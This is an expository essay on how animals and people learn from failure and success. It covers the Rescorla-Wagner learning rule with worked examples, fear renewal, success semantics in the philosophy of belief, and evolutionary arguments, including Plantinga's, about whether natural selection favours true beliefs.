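John Stuart Mill, who edited his father's book, replied to Bain in a note to the same edition. He agreed that we believe something when we are ready to act on it, but he thought the analysis incomplete. Bain distinguished two kinds of link between ideas only by whether they lead to action. If their effects differ, Mill argued, the links themselves must differ, and Bain had not explained how. This gap also affects Bain's account of correction, because we cannot tell what a failure changes without knowing how the links differ.

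A century later psychologists had a quantity for failure to change. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, proposed a rule for how animals learn that a signal, such as a tone, comes before an outcome, such as food or a shock. They called the strength of this link V. After each trial it changes as follows:

change in V = αβ(λ − total V)

*How common is a common error term?* explains each term. λ is the amount of learning the outcome can support, which we can set at 1 when food comes and 0 when it does not. Total V is the combined strength of all the signals present, so it measures how much the animal expects the food. The difference in brackets is the *prediction error*, the gap between what happened and what the animal expected. α is the learning rate for the signal, and β is the learning rate for the outcome. A loud tone, for example, has a higher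 α than a faint one.

Suppose αβ is 0.3 and a dog hears a new tone. Food follows the tone on the first three trials and then stops coming.

| Trial | Food? | V before | Prediction error | Change in V | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0 | 1 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | yes | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | yes | 0.51 | 0.49 | +0.15 | 0.66 |
| 4 | no | 0.66 | −0.66 | −0.20 | 0.46 |
| 5 | no | 0.46 | −0.46 | −0.14 | 0.32 |

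The same bracketed term can raise or lower V. While the food is better than the dog expects, V rises. When the food stops, the error becomes negative and V falls. Psychologists call this decline *extinction*.

The rule supports Bain on repetition. If the food had kept coming for five trials, V would have reached 0.83, less than three times the 0.30 it reached after the first trial. Each gain is smaller than the last because an animal that already expects food has less to learn from getting it. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* (2026) reports that experiments show shrinking gains like these.

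Bain would have disliked the starting point, because the dog's confidence builds up from nothing and is still modest after one meal. Setting αβ to 0.9 would bring the model closer to his view. One success would then raise V to 0.90, and one failure would lower it to 0.09. This matches his remarks that a single success is enough and that a single breach can undo a long series. But he also describes first impressions that no amount of contradiction can unseat. Between 0 and 1, only an αβ of 0 would make V immune to contradiction, and at that value the dog would never have learned anything.

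The rule covers only part of what a practical failure involves. In a Pavlovian experiment, the dog's actions don't affect whether food comes, so a tone without food is a disappointment rather than a failed action. These experiments therefore show how animals register errors, what they blame and how much they change. They reveal less about correction through acting, which Edward Thorndike studied in cats that learned to solve puzzles by trial and error. Animals can also learn with nothing at stake. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes experiments by Edward Tolman and others in which animals explored freely without reward, and what they learned later guided their behaviour.

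Prediction errors also have a counterpart in the brain. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that 55 to 80 per cent of dopamine neurons in macaques fired more when a reward came unexpectedly, did not change when a fully expected reward came, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. A brain with such neurons registers the absence of something, as noticing a failure often requires. Dudhabhate and Costa add that inhibiting dopamine neurons had effects like those of a disappointing outcome, so the signal seems to cause learning as well as accompany it. They stress that many dopamine neurons do not respond to rewards in this way.

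### Sharing out credit and blame

Total V in the rule covers every signal present, which explains *blocking*, a finding that surprised psychologists in the 1960s. Leon Kamin first taught rats that one signal came before a shock. He then presented that signal together with a new one just before each shock, but the rats learned little or nothing about the new signal.

Suppose that the signals are a noise and a light, and that for one rat the noise has already reached a V of 1. When the two signals come together and the shock follows, total V and λ are both 1, so the prediction error is zero and the light gains nothing. A second rat, which has met neither signal before, gets the same noise-and-light trials, but its first error is 1. With αβ at 0.3, each signal gains 0.30 on the first trial and 0.12 on the second, and each ends up with about half of the total.

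Two later findings support this explanation. If the outcome changes when the new signal appears, for instance by becoming larger, rats do learn about the new signal, as they should if they learn from errors. Dudhabhate and Costa also describe an experiment by Steinberg and colleagues in which directly stimulating rats' dopamine neurons was enough to make the rats learn about a signal that would otherwise have been blocked.

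*The Rescorla-Wagner Model* (Wasserman and Castro, 2022) presents the rule as the culmination of Hume's theory of how we judge that one thing causes another. The rule preserves his idea that expectations come from experience without reasoning. But Hume usually described custom as a habit of expecting one thing after another, produced by repeatedly pairing them, and blocking shows that repeated pairing is not enough. The habit also depends on whether the creature already expected the outcome for some other reason. Bain could have welcomed this finding, because the first signal that works keeps the creature from learning later ones.

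*From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* points out that, under the rule, all the signals present share the effect of a missing reward, just as they share the effect of a reward. Suppose a tone and a light each have a V of 0.5, and no food follows when they appear together. The error is −1, and each signal's V falls by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.2. The dog treats the two signals alike, even if the tone still reliably predicts food and only the light has stopped predicting it.

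Further experience can show which generalisation is at fault. If the dog sometimes hears the tone alone and gets food, its expectation of food recovers for the tone but not for the light. The baker could likewise check her oven by using it for another dough. Blaming the right generalisation may therefore depend less on cleverness than on having occasions to rely on each one without the other. If the creature always relies on them together, it can't tell which one is at fault, however many failures it meets.

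### Where animals depart from the rule

The best evidence for Bain's idea that one experience can be enough comes from animals that have been ill. In 1955 the American psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues let rats drink sweetened water while exposing them to radiation that made them sick. After one such exposure, the rats avoided the sweet water. In later experiments, rats formed this kind of aversion even when the illness came hours after the taste. Bain's remark that a creature which has suffered once expects to suffer every time fits these rats better than it fits the dog in the table.

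Bain's explanation for the strength of a first belief fits less well. He thought it comes from the strength of the impulses behind the action. In 1966 Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweet water from a spout that also set off a flash and a click at each lick. They made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks. The rats that had been ill later avoided the sweet taste but not the flash and click. The shocked rats did the reverse. Both groups had a strong motive to avoid what had hurt them, but each treated only one kind of sign as a warning. The rats seem to have been ready in advance to connect tastes with illness, and sights and sounds with pain from outside.

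The simplest form of the Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot reproduce this. If rats learn more about the taste than about the flash when the outcome is illness, the taste must have the higher α. Rats should then also learn more about the taste when the outcome is a shock, because β is the same for both signals. *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* nevertheless treats a signal's relevance as something the model can capture, which is possible only if α depends on the outcome as well as the signal. The researchers used relevance to explain how people adjusted their reaching movements. A display showing an error affected the movements quickly, while a tone and a light with no natural connection to reaching gained influence slowly. Only some pairings, then, seem to produce confidence after one trial.

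A readiness of this kind helps an animal identify the cause of a failure. A rat that falls ill has seen, heard and smelled many things since its last meal, but it is inclined to suspect the taste and so ignores most of the rest. The rat will be wrong when the food was harmless and something else caused the illness. It will then be slow to discover the mistake, because it now avoids that taste.

Animals also depart from the rule in how long they persist after a reward stops. Suppose one pigeon has received food for every peck at a key, and another for a random half of its pecks. When the food stops, the second pigeon usually goes on pecking longer. Applied to pecking, the rule implies the opposite. With αβ at 0.3, the first pigeon's V would be close to 1 by the end of training, while the second's would hover around 0.5. V would then fall below 0.2 after five unrewarded pecks in the first pigeon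 and after three in the second.

This counts against the idea that each failure wears away confidence, since the pigeon that has failed more often is harder to discourage. But it fits Bain's emphasis on unbroken uniformity. The first empty peck is new to a pigeon that has always got food. If a pigeon gets food only half the time, any three pecks in a row have a one in eight chance of being empty, so it can hardly notice when the food stops. A generalisation that works only some of the time can therefore persist longer after it stops being useful than one that used to work every time.

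Psychologists have known about many of the rule's defects for decades. Dudhabhate and Costa note that it does not represent time within a trial. It also fails to explain why animals learn more slowly about a signal that they have often met with nothing following it. That effect resembles Bain's claim about the hold of first experiences, although here the animal's first experience was that the signal meant nothing. *Why is the Rescorla-Wagner model so influential?* nevertheless says that the rule's influence is hard to overestimate, and attributes it to the long search for principles of learning that apply in many areas. Researchers still build on the rule's central idea that errors drive learning. Dudhabhate and Costa do not mention Mill, but they also see some force in his complaint, because the rule does not clearly define V apart from its connection with what the animal does.

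### Whether failure removes a generalisation

The rule wrongly predicts that repeated failure erases learning. After ten failures in a row, V falls from 1 to 0.03, so the animal should be almost indistinguishable from one that never learned the link. In Pavlov's earlier experiments, dogs stopped salivating at a signal once food no longer followed it, but after a rest some of the salivation came back without any further food.

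The American psychologist Mark Bouton showed that the loss of a learned fear can depend on the surroundings. In 1979 he and Robert Bolles taught rats in one box to fear a tone that came before a shock. They then moved the rats to a different box and sounded the tone without shocks until the fear faded. When they put the rats back in the first box and sounded the tone, the fear returned. Later experiments found that it can also return in a third box where the rats have had neither kind of training, though usually less strongly.

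The rule can explain why the fear returns if we treat the box as a signal too. Suppose that the tone starts at 1 and the second box at 0, and that they are equally noticeable. As the tone sounds without shocks, both values fall equally until they add up to zero. The tone is then at 0.5 and the box at −0.5, so the box has become a sign of safety. When the rat leaves the box, the tone still has half its strength, so the fear comes back. However, in further experiments Bouton found little evidence that the box itself had become a sign of safety. He concluded that the rat keeps the original link and learns a second one, that the tone is harmless, which it recalls mainly in the place where it learned it.

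Fear in people behaves similarly. In exposure therapy, people face what they fear, without being harmed, until the fear declines. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, note that the relief is often partial and temporary. Someone who lost their fear of dogs during therapy in a clinic may freeze when they meet a dog in the park.

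These findings suggest that failure usually limits a generalisation rather than removing it. The rats began with something like "the tone means a shock" and ended with "the tone means a shock, except in this box". Bain came close to this in his 1869 note, where he wrote that experience shows us only that the uniformity we assumed breaks down at certain points, and that everywhere else we go on with our original force. The rats were even less moderate than that, because they extended the frightening lesson to new places more readily than the reassuring one that corrected it.

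Mill described something similar with sunsets. People once believed that the sun moves and the earth stays still, because that is how a sunset looks. Astronomers gradually replaced that belief, but the old way of seeing survived. Mill reported that he could see a sunset either way, as the sun dipping or as the earth tilting, and that many people who know the truth can see it only the old way.

Keeping the old link is often sensible. A stag that finds a brook dry in August is better off remembering that brooks have water, since the same brook may be full in October. If the failure had a local cause, a local exception is the right lesson. But if the generalisation was false everywhere and the creature has met failure in only one place, it will treat a general mistake as a local exception and repeat the mistake elsewhere. It therefore learns more from failures in several places than from the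 same number of failures in one.

Limited correction can also leave people with a habit that contradicts what they say. After the therapy, the person who freezes in the park may sincerely hold the opinion that most dogs are harmless. That opinion is true, but they are still ready to act as if dogs were dangerous.

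## Whether success shows that a belief is true

When an action succeeds, people naturally assume that the beliefs behind it were true. A stag that runs to a glistening surface and drinks seems to have been right about that surface. Some philosophers go further and use success to explain what it is for a belief to be true.

### Ramsey's chicken

The idea goes back to a short passage in *Facts and Propositions* (1927), Ramsey's half of a symposium with G. E. Moore. In Ramsey's example, a chicken has had unpleasant experiences with a kind of caterpillar and no longer eats them. We can say that it believes these caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it avoids them because of those experiences. Ramsey suggested that this is a belief about poison because avoiding the caterpillars is useful if, and only if, they are poisonous. The chicken's belief is therefore true if avoiding the caterpillars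 is useful.

In Ramsey's example, usefulness determines what the chicken believes, but whether that belief is true depends on the caterpillars, so the account does not turn truth into a kind of usefulness. Just before the passage, Ramsey argued that "it is true that Caesar was murdered" means no more than "Caesar was murdered". He offered the chicken as an account of one simple kind of belief, then turned to the beliefs that people put into words.

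The chicken cannot easily find out whether it is right about the caterpillars. If they are harmless, it misses a good meal each time it walks past one. But it comes to no harm whether or not they are poisonous, so its continued good health is no evidence either way.

### From the chicken to all beliefs

In 1990 the philosopher J. T. Whyte extended Ramsey's suggestion to every belief. *Success semantics* is the resulting view that a belief's truth condition is what would make the actions based on it succeed. We can set it out in four premises:

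1. A belief combines with a desire to cause an action.
2. The action succeeds if it fulfils the desire.
3. For each belief there is a condition that guarantees the success of the actions it would cause, whatever the desire.
4. That condition is the belief's truth condition.

The words "whatever the desire" are important because acting on a false belief can still satisfy a particular desire. Someone who believes that there is water in a flask may drink from it when thirsty, and lemonade would quench their thirst too. But the same person might fill a steam iron from the flask, and lemonade would ruin the iron. The more desires we consider, the fewer conditions would satisfy all of them, and Whyte's idea is that only the presence of water would satisfy every one.

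Even if all four premises are true, one success does not show that a belief is true. The premises would guarantee that a true belief leads to success, but a false belief can also lead to success, as it did for the drinker with the lemonade. If truth guaranteed success, however, a single failure would prove the belief false.

The first premise treats a belief as something a person either has or lacks, but people also half-believe things. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) gives the example of Ida, who is 50 per cent confident of some claim. Someone offers her a bet that pays $500 if the claim is false and costs her nothing if it is true. She wants money, so she accepts, and her action succeeds if the claim is false. It seems, then, that her half-belief in the claim should count as a belief in its opposite. A defender can reply that we should ask how Ida would act if she were certain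 of the claim, since she would then see no point in the bet. That seems fair, but it makes what Ida half-believes depend on actions she is not yet ready to take.

### What counts as success

According to the second premise, an action succeeds if it fulfils a desire. But a desire for cherries is fulfilled only by cherries, so we have to know what a person desires before we can say whether their action succeeded. If we work that out by asking what their actions would bring about if their beliefs were true, we are reasoning in a circle, which is the basis for the charge that success already presupposes truth.

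Whyte replied that we can identify some basic desires without mentioning beliefs. Eating cherries ends the desire for them and makes the person more likely to repeat whatever got them the cherries. A punch in the stomach may also end the desire, but it doesn't make the person more likely to repeat whatever led to the punch. Whyte saw a difficulty with this. Suppose Prema wants only real cherries but can't tell them from imitations. Imitations will end her craving, and she will go back to the same shop, although she did not get what she wanted. Whyte therefore added that the object of a desire is what would go on satisfying the person however much their senses improved. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we cannot say which changes to Prema's senses would be improvements without assuming something about what she wants.

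A defender does better to start from bodily urges such as thirst. On this view, a thirsty creature wants the relief itself, and it can hardly be mistaken about whether it has got that. More complicated desires and beliefs can then be explained in stages. This fits Bain's stag well, but it limits what the stag's success can show. At this first stage, the stag was right that the surface would relieve its thirst, but it was not yet right or wrong about whether it was water, because anything else that relieved thirst would have done as well.

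We ordinarily say that a person found the station because their belief about the way was true. *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* points out that success semantics reverses this order, explaining the truth of beliefs by the success of actions. One worry is that this makes the ordinary explanation empty, like saying that a pill sends people to sleep because it is a sleeping pill. But success semantics defines truth by a whole range of possible actions, and the ordinary explanation concerns only one of them, so it is no emptier than saying that some salt dissolved because salt is soluble.

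### Two errors that cancel

The third premise, that some condition guarantees success, has attracted the most criticism. Suppose a traveller comes out of a station and wants to reach a café. She believes that the café is to the west and that the station door faces north, so she turns left. In fact the café is to the east and the door faces south. Left from a south-facing door is east, so she walks straight to the café. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018) gives a similar case, in which someone catches the four o'clock train despite believing that it leaves at five, because their watch is an hour fast.

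The traveller's success does not show that her beliefs were true. This alone does not refute Whyte, who held that truth is enough for success but not that success requires it. Correcting one of her errors does raise an objection. Suppose she realises that the door faces south but still thinks the café is to the west. Her new true belief makes her turn right, and she misses the café.

Defenders of success semantics reply that an action rests on several beliefs at once, and that we should compare different actions that share one of them. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, likens this to solving simultaneous equations. The truth of beliefs A, B and C together guarantees that one action succeeds, and the truth of A, D and E together guarantees that another does. Belief A contributes its truth condition in every case.

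The comparison would also expose the traveller's mistakes. If she leaves by the same door for a museum that she rightly believes is to the east, she will turn right and walk west. If she sets out for the café with a compass, she will go west and miss it. Whyte accepted that a false belief can lead to one lucky success, but held that if all the actions a belief could lead to would succeed, the belief must be true. Nobody performs all those actions. If the traveller only walks from that door to that café, she will succeed every time and never have a reason to doubt either belief.

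### Obstacles nobody thought of

In 1994, the American philosopher Robert Brandom pressed the objection that an action can fail even if every belief behind it is true. A person may be right about which kitchen cupboard holds the cookies and still not get one because the cupboard is locked. Whyte's answer was that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way. If the cupboard is locked, this belief is false, so the failure does come from a false belief.

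Nanay argues that this answer fails whichever way we understand the extra belief. If it is a belief that people need in order to act at all, it need only be the belief that they have a chance of success, because people often try things that they are not sure will work. The truth of that belief does not guarantee success. If it is instead whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the others, then truth guarantees success only because we have defined the extra belief that way.

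The philosophers Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel tried to make the extra beliefs less demanding. They argued that someone who drinks from a flask need not have thought about holes in it, because a successful drink would justify the belief that there are none. González de Prado Salas replies that this works only if the drink succeeds. The cases that need explaining are those in which the flask leaks, and a failed drink gives no reason to believe that it has no holes.

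González de Prado Salas is less worried than Nanay about the extra belief being true by definition, since we could still compare different actions to find out what each ordinary belief contributes. But the comparison never ends. Suppose a cook believes that the water in a pot is boiling. Cooking pasta in it could fail because the pasta is rotten, so we also consider using the water to set a thermometer to 100 °C, which rotten pasta would not affect. Salt in the water could spoil the thermometer reading but not the pasta. Comparing these two actions seems to isolate the boiling, but very low air pressure would spoil both, because the water would then boil at a much lower temperature. We can look for a third action that low pressure would not affect, but something else might spoil all three. A chicken does so few things with its beliefs about caterpillars that we would run out of actions to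 compare almost immediately.

This is a serious objection to using success to determine exactly what a belief is about. It matters less for the ordinary view that people with true beliefs tend to get what they want, since that view allows for exceptions.

### Weaker links between truth and success

The British philosopher Simon Blackburn gave up the guarantee. On his version, a bird's representation refers to an insect if the successful actions it leads to typically succeed partly because of something about the insect. A gust of wind that spoils the catch is no longer a problem, because Blackburn set out to explain only the successes. He also excluded accidental successes, such as the traveller's.

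It is hard to say which successes are accidents, though, without already knowing what the creature believes. Related theories use a species' evolutionary history to decide which successes are normal. González de Prado Salas raises the further difficulty that the bird's catch also depends on the state of the air. Blackburn hoped to set aside conditions that all successful action needs, such as gravity. But certain conditions in the air might be necessary for catching any flying insect and irrelevant to catching worms under water. They would then help explain every catch of a flying insect, although the bird's representation is surely not about them.

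Nanay also drops the guarantee and applies the theory only to the mental states that directly guide movements. To pick up an apple, a person has to represent its position, size and weight. Getting these right makes success more likely, whatever else the person believes, though the apple might still explode when touched. Nanay does not count these states as beliefs. People who put on goggles that shift everything to the left miss when they throw a ball at a basket, learn to hit it, and then miss again when they take the goggles off. As they relearn the throw, their belief about the basket's position stays the same, but something that guides the throw has changed.

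The difficulty for this version is that too many conditions make success more likely. González de Prado Salas imagines a frog in the northern hemisphere shooting its tongue at a fly. The frog is more likely to succeed if the fly is in the northern hemisphere than if it is elsewhere in the universe, but the frog is not representing hemispheres. If we choose the condition that makes success most likely, we have to include the absence of gusts and falling leaves, which the frog isn't representing either.

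So neither version satisfactorily defines what a belief is about. Both still link being right to succeeding, though more loosely, and Ramsey may have wanted no more than that for beliefs in general. He asked why we should want to believe what is true, "except because the effects of these feelings are more often satisfactory".

### James and Russell on what works

William James made a bolder claim in his lecture *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*. He described the true as "only the expedient in the way of our thinking", and he took the same view of right conduct. He meant expedient in the long run and on the whole, because a belief that suits all our experience so far may not suit later experience. But he also wrote that a belief could be expedient "in almost any fashion".

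Russell devoted a chapter of *Philosophical Essays* (1910) to James's conception of truth. In a later book, *A History of Western Philosophy*, he objected that someone who says that Hitler exists does not mean that the effects of believing it are good. A belief can have good effects without being true. A patient who falsely believes that an operation almost never goes wrong may sleep better the night before, but sleeping well does not make the operation safe.

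According to an article in The Harvard Crimson, Russell distorted James's view to refute it quickly. James protested that he never meant that a belief is true whenever it is useful to the person who holds it. His phrase "in almost any fashion" makes his denial hard to accept, and Russell's objection does refute the claim that "true" simply means "useful".

The best reply is to return to the chicken and ask what the usefulness depends on. The patient would sleep well whether or not the operation was safe, so that benefit has no bearing on whether the belief is true. But if the patient wants to survive, whether choosing the operation works out depends on how safe it is. Ramsey counted only this second kind of usefulness. He conceded Russell's point about what "true" means, but kept James's idea that true beliefs matter because of what we can do with them. Misak (2026), who defends a pragmatist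 account of truth, similarly holds that we mean one thing by truth but have a range of ways to assess what is true. Success in action could be one of those ways without being the same thing as truth.

### How much one success or failure shows

If success is only a way of assessing a belief, how much should it change our minds? Suppose that an action succeeds with probability 0.9 if the belief behind it is true and 0.6 if it is false. Obstacles sometimes make the action fail even when the belief is true, and it often succeeds when the belief is false because many errors do not affect the outcome. Suppose also that we initially give the belief a probability of 0.5 of being true.

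Suppose there are 200 such beliefs, half of them true, and one action is based on each. The 100 true beliefs lead to 90 successes and the 100 false ones to 60. Of the 150 successes, 90 came from true beliefs, so after a success the probability that the belief is true is 90/150, or 0.60. Of the 50 failures, 10 came from true beliefs, so after a failure the probability is 10/50, or 0.20. The probability starts at 0.50, so one success raises it by 0.10 and one failure lowers it by 0.30.

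Failure has three times the effect of success here because it is three times as rare. The rarer result always changes the probability of the belief more, in exact proportion to its rarity relative to the other result. Success therefore has the greater effect when failure has many other causes and so is more common than success. An angler who believes that trout lie under a certain bank will fail at most casts even if the belief is true, because the trout may not be hungry or may have seen the line. For example, a cast might succeed with probability 0.3 if the belief is true and 0.1 if it is false.

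| Action | Success if belief true | Success if belief false | Probability of belief after a success | Probability of belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errand | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Cast for trout | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Most casts catch nothing, so one catch should influence an angler's beliefs much more than one empty cast. People therefore learn more from failure than from success only in activities that usually go well. Where most attempts fail anyway, people have good reason to keep a belief after a failure, and a false belief can survive many failures.

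### What repeated success supports

If each errand is a separate test, five successes in a row raise the probability that the belief is true from 0.50 to 0.88, and ten raise it to 0.98. But repeated successes are often not separate tests. The traveller's two errors cancel every time she goes from that door to that café, so she learns almost nothing new about where the café is by repeating the trip. If whatever determines success or failure is fixed for a given errand, the first success raises the probability to 0.60, and a hundred repetitions raise it no further.

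Acting on a belief successfully in more varied situations gives better evidence that it is true, but only for the kinds of situation tried. A stag that has found water at a hundred glistening surfaces in a forest has good evidence that glistening surfaces in the forest are water. The same successes also fit the wider generalisation that all glistening surfaces are water. Both generalisations led the stag to expect water every time, so its successes cannot favour the wider one. It could test one against the other only by trying glistening surfaces outside the forest. Arguments from the success of a scientific theory to its truth face the same difficulty.

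The stag's successes give some support to its expectation of water at the next brook in the same forest, and probably to its expectation about a pond in a similar forest nearby. They support an expectation of water at a salt flat much less, because the conditions that made glitter a good sign of water in the forest may not hold there.

Repeated success, then, supports the conclusion that a way of acting is reliable in the kind of case where the creature has tried it. The traveller is entitled to rely on turning left out of that door to reach the café, and she would be right to recommend it to a friend. If the friend asks which side of the station the café is on, she will say it is to the west.

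## What natural selection corrects and what it leaves alone

A fawn that trusts wolves will probably be killed before it can learn to avoid them. But if fawns differ in how wary they are, and their young inherit the difference, the wary ones will leave more descendants. After enough generations, the trusting fawns will have died out without any fawn changing its mind, and nearly every fawn will run from the first wolf it sees.

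Failure can therefore correct a lineage as well as a learner. Natural selection requires only two of the five conditions for correction by failure, which are that animals act on the generalisation and that they do worse because it is false. None of them has to notice the failure, blame the right belief or survive. Selection also requires that some animals already generalise in a better way and pass it on.

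Selection is also much slower than learning. Suppose that half a population has a habit that makes each animal leave 1 per cent fewer offspring, and that the young always inherit the habit. Selection would take about 460 generations to reduce the habit to one animal in a hundred. For people, that would be more than 11,000 years.

Selection depends on how many young an animal leaves, which may have little to do with what the animal was trying to do. If farmers prefer to breed from birds that are easy to handle, the trust that got Russell's chicken killed will spread through the flock.

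Inheritance also affects what an animal learns from its own failures. A sick rat, for example, suspects what it tasted and ignores what it saw. More generally, the philosopher Quine (1969) argued in *Natural Kinds* that every reasonable expectation depends on a resemblance between circumstances, so a creature needs some sense of which things are alike before it can learn from experience. Quine thought that people and animals are born with this sense, and that selection presumably made it fit the regularities of nature to the extent that it does, because creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before they reproduce.

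This may explain why our generalisations have worked so far, but it does not solve the problem of induction. Quine also thought that people outgrow the sense of similarity they inherit. They learn to group things in ways that give better predictions, and theoretical science eventually uses standards of similarity very different from an animal's. For example, a whale looks like a fish, but grouping it with cows better predicts how it breathes.

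### Peirce on unpractical subjects

Quine's remark applies only to inductions that affect survival or reproduction. Peirce had noticed this limit almost a century earlier, in *The Fixation of Belief*. He called being logical about practical matters the most useful quality an animal can have, and thought natural selection might therefore have produced it. In another version of the text, he explains that he means reasoning that is fruitful as well as safe, so an animal that never drew conclusions would not count as logical. He thought an animal probably gains more, on other subjects, from having its mind filled with "pleasing and encouraging visions, independently of their truth". Selection might then make people reason badly about what he called "unpractical subjects".

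Selection plausibly does not correct opinions that make no difference to how anyone lives. Peirce's further suggestion, that it encourages false opinions of this kind, is harder to support, because the false opinions would have to do some good. One that keeps a hunter cheerful may help him by making him hunt longer, but then it is no longer entirely unpractical. The philosophers Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, cite a 2009 review by Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett of ways in which evolution might favour false beliefs. The most plausible case McKay and Dennett found was people's unrealistically positive view of themselves and their prospects. Such a view affects what people attempt, so their best example concerns a practical subject.

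### Plantinga's argument

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga argues that selection would not secure true beliefs even about practical matters. His target is the combination of evolution with naturalism, which he defines as the view that there is no God or anything like God. He has no objection to the idea that God guided evolution. The argument that Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, sets out has four premises and a conclusion:

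1. Natural selection acts on behaviour, and it acts on beliefs only in so far as they are connected with behaviour.
2. If naturalism is true, the content of a belief probably has no effect on behaviour.
3. Even if content does affect behaviour, false beliefs can lead to useful actions just as true ones can.
4. If the first three premises are right, anyone who accepts both naturalism and evolution should consider it unlikely, or at least impossible to estimate, that most human beliefs are true.
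5. Such a person therefore has a reason to doubt everything they believe, including naturalism and evolution.

The second premise assumes that, for a naturalist, a belief is a structure in the brain. Electrical impulses from that structure move the muscles, and Plantinga thinks they would move them in the same way if the belief had different content. He estimates the probability that content affects behaviour at 0.3. He is willing to put the probability that our faculties are reliable at 0.9 if it does and 0.2 if it does not. The overall probability that they are reliable is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Plantinga admits that exact figures are laughable here, but he needs only to show that the probability is low or unknown.

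For the third premise he imagines Paul, a prehistoric hominid who meets a hungry tiger and runs. Paul may run because he thinks the tiger is dangerous, but he would also run if he thought it was a friendly cat, wanted to pet it, and believed that the best way to pet it was to run away.

Plantinga supports the step from an unknown probability to doubt with the example of a thermometer from a factory whose owner hates technology and deliberately makes some of the instruments unreliable. You would not trust its reading, even if you did not know how many were faulty. You cannot check your own faculties the way you could check a thermometer against another one, because you would have to use those faculties to do it.

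### Replies to Plantinga

Paul's beliefs about the tiger save him once, but they would soon get him into trouble in other situations, because beliefs combine with many different desires. On a cold night, for example, he might want something large and furry to sleep against. Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, also point out that natural selection can only work with the variations that occur. Zebras do not shoot lions with machine guns, though it would work well, because no ancestral zebra had one. Similarly, we can conceive of many sets of false beliefs that would keep a hominid alive, but this does not show that any hominids had them.

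Plantinga has a better example, in which Paul thinks that every plant and animal is a witch. He believes that this witch has ripe fruit and that witch is about to pounce. These beliefs are strictly false, yet they guide him as well as ours would. But he relies only on the fruit being ripe and the tiger being about to pounce, and he is right about both. His belief that plants and animals are witches is a theoretical generalisation, since nothing he does would fail because it is false. If he began asking trees for rain, he would be acting on that belief, and his action could fail because of it. The example therefore supports Peirce's view that selection leaves unpractical opinions alone, but it gives us little reason to doubt practical ones.

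Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, reject the second premise. They think Plantinga treats the content of a belief as a label we could change without changing anything else. If someone swaps the labels on the 3 and 4 keys of a calculator, the key now marked 4 still enters a 3, because what a key stands for depends on how it is connected to the rest of the machine. Similarly, a brain state that never made anyone avoid snakes, however much they wanted not to be bitten, could hardly be the belief that snakes are dangerous.

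In another version of the premise, Plantinga allows that the brain state fixes the belief's content. He argues that the state still moves the muscles in the same way whether the belief is true or false, so a belief that helps its owner is as likely to be false as true. If a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs, each with an even chance of being true, the probability that at least three quarters of them are true is less than 10⁻⁵⁸. Boudry and Vlerick answer with a hominid who believes that a mushroom is harmless. He will eat it whether or not he is right, but if he is wrong, it will harm him. The assumption of an even chance is therefore unjustified. So is the assumption of independence, because a creature with poor eyesight will be wrong about many things at once.

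In *Crossing the Milvian bridge* (2015), Griffiths and Wilkins consider which kinds of belief selection gives us reason to trust. They call any connection between truth and evolutionary success a Milvian bridge, after the battle at which Constantine defeated a rival emperor in 312, a victory traditionally attributed to the truth of his Christian beliefs. In their other chapter, Wilkins and Griffiths argue that it is a mistake to ask whether selection favours truth or fitness. Some frogs signal by waving a leg. Biologists can ask whether this evolved because it is silent or because other frogs can see it beside a noisy stream, but it makes no sense to ask whether it evolved for visibility or for fitness, because visibility is how it increased fitness. Getting things right could increase fitness in the same way. The human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent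 of its oxygen, and Wilkins and Griffiths cannot see what benefit could outweigh this demand for oxygen if not true beliefs.

This is a good reason to think that brains evolved to get things right, but it does not show how often they succeed. The function of an acorn is to grow into an oak, and very few do. Wilkins and Griffiths claim only that animals get as much relevant truth as their limited resources allow. For everyday beliefs about the objects around us, that is probably a lot, because our ancestors used such beliefs constantly and errors in them are harmful.

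They defend scientific beliefs indirectly. Being right about quantum mechanics didn't help anyone's ancestors survive, but people can use their everyday abilities to check data and arguments, and to discover where those abilities go wrong. Boudry and Vlerick add that these abilities don't have to be very reliable to begin with, since beliefs that are weak at first can support one another as evidence accumulates. Plantinga would object that all this checking uses the faculties in question. It does, but that is a problem only if he has first given us a good reason to distrust them.

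Griffiths and Wilkins find no such bridge for religious beliefs, or for moral beliefs if these are meant to describe objective moral facts. The leading evolutionary explanations of religion, such as that it binds groups together, would work equally well if every religion were false. Wilkins and Griffiths add that this does not disprove any religion, and that someone with independent reasons for a religious belief still has them. Fitelson and Sober similarly expect people to be more reliable on practical issues than in philosophy, theology and theoretical science.

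### When frequent error pays

On some practical matters, an animal can be wrong nearly every time and still be better off. Suppose it hears a rustle that might be a predator. If it flees when there is no predator, it wastes energy, and if it stays when there is one, it may die. Let p be the probability of a predator. The expected cost of fleeing is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, and the expected cost of staying is p times the cost of a missed predator. Fleeing is better when

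p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed predator)

If a false alarm does an animal 1 unit of harm and a missed predator does 99, the animal does better to flee whenever the probability of a predator is above 1 per cent. When the probability is 2 per cent, an animal that always flees is wrong 98 times in 100 and suffers 98 units of harm, while one that always stays is wrong twice and suffers 198.

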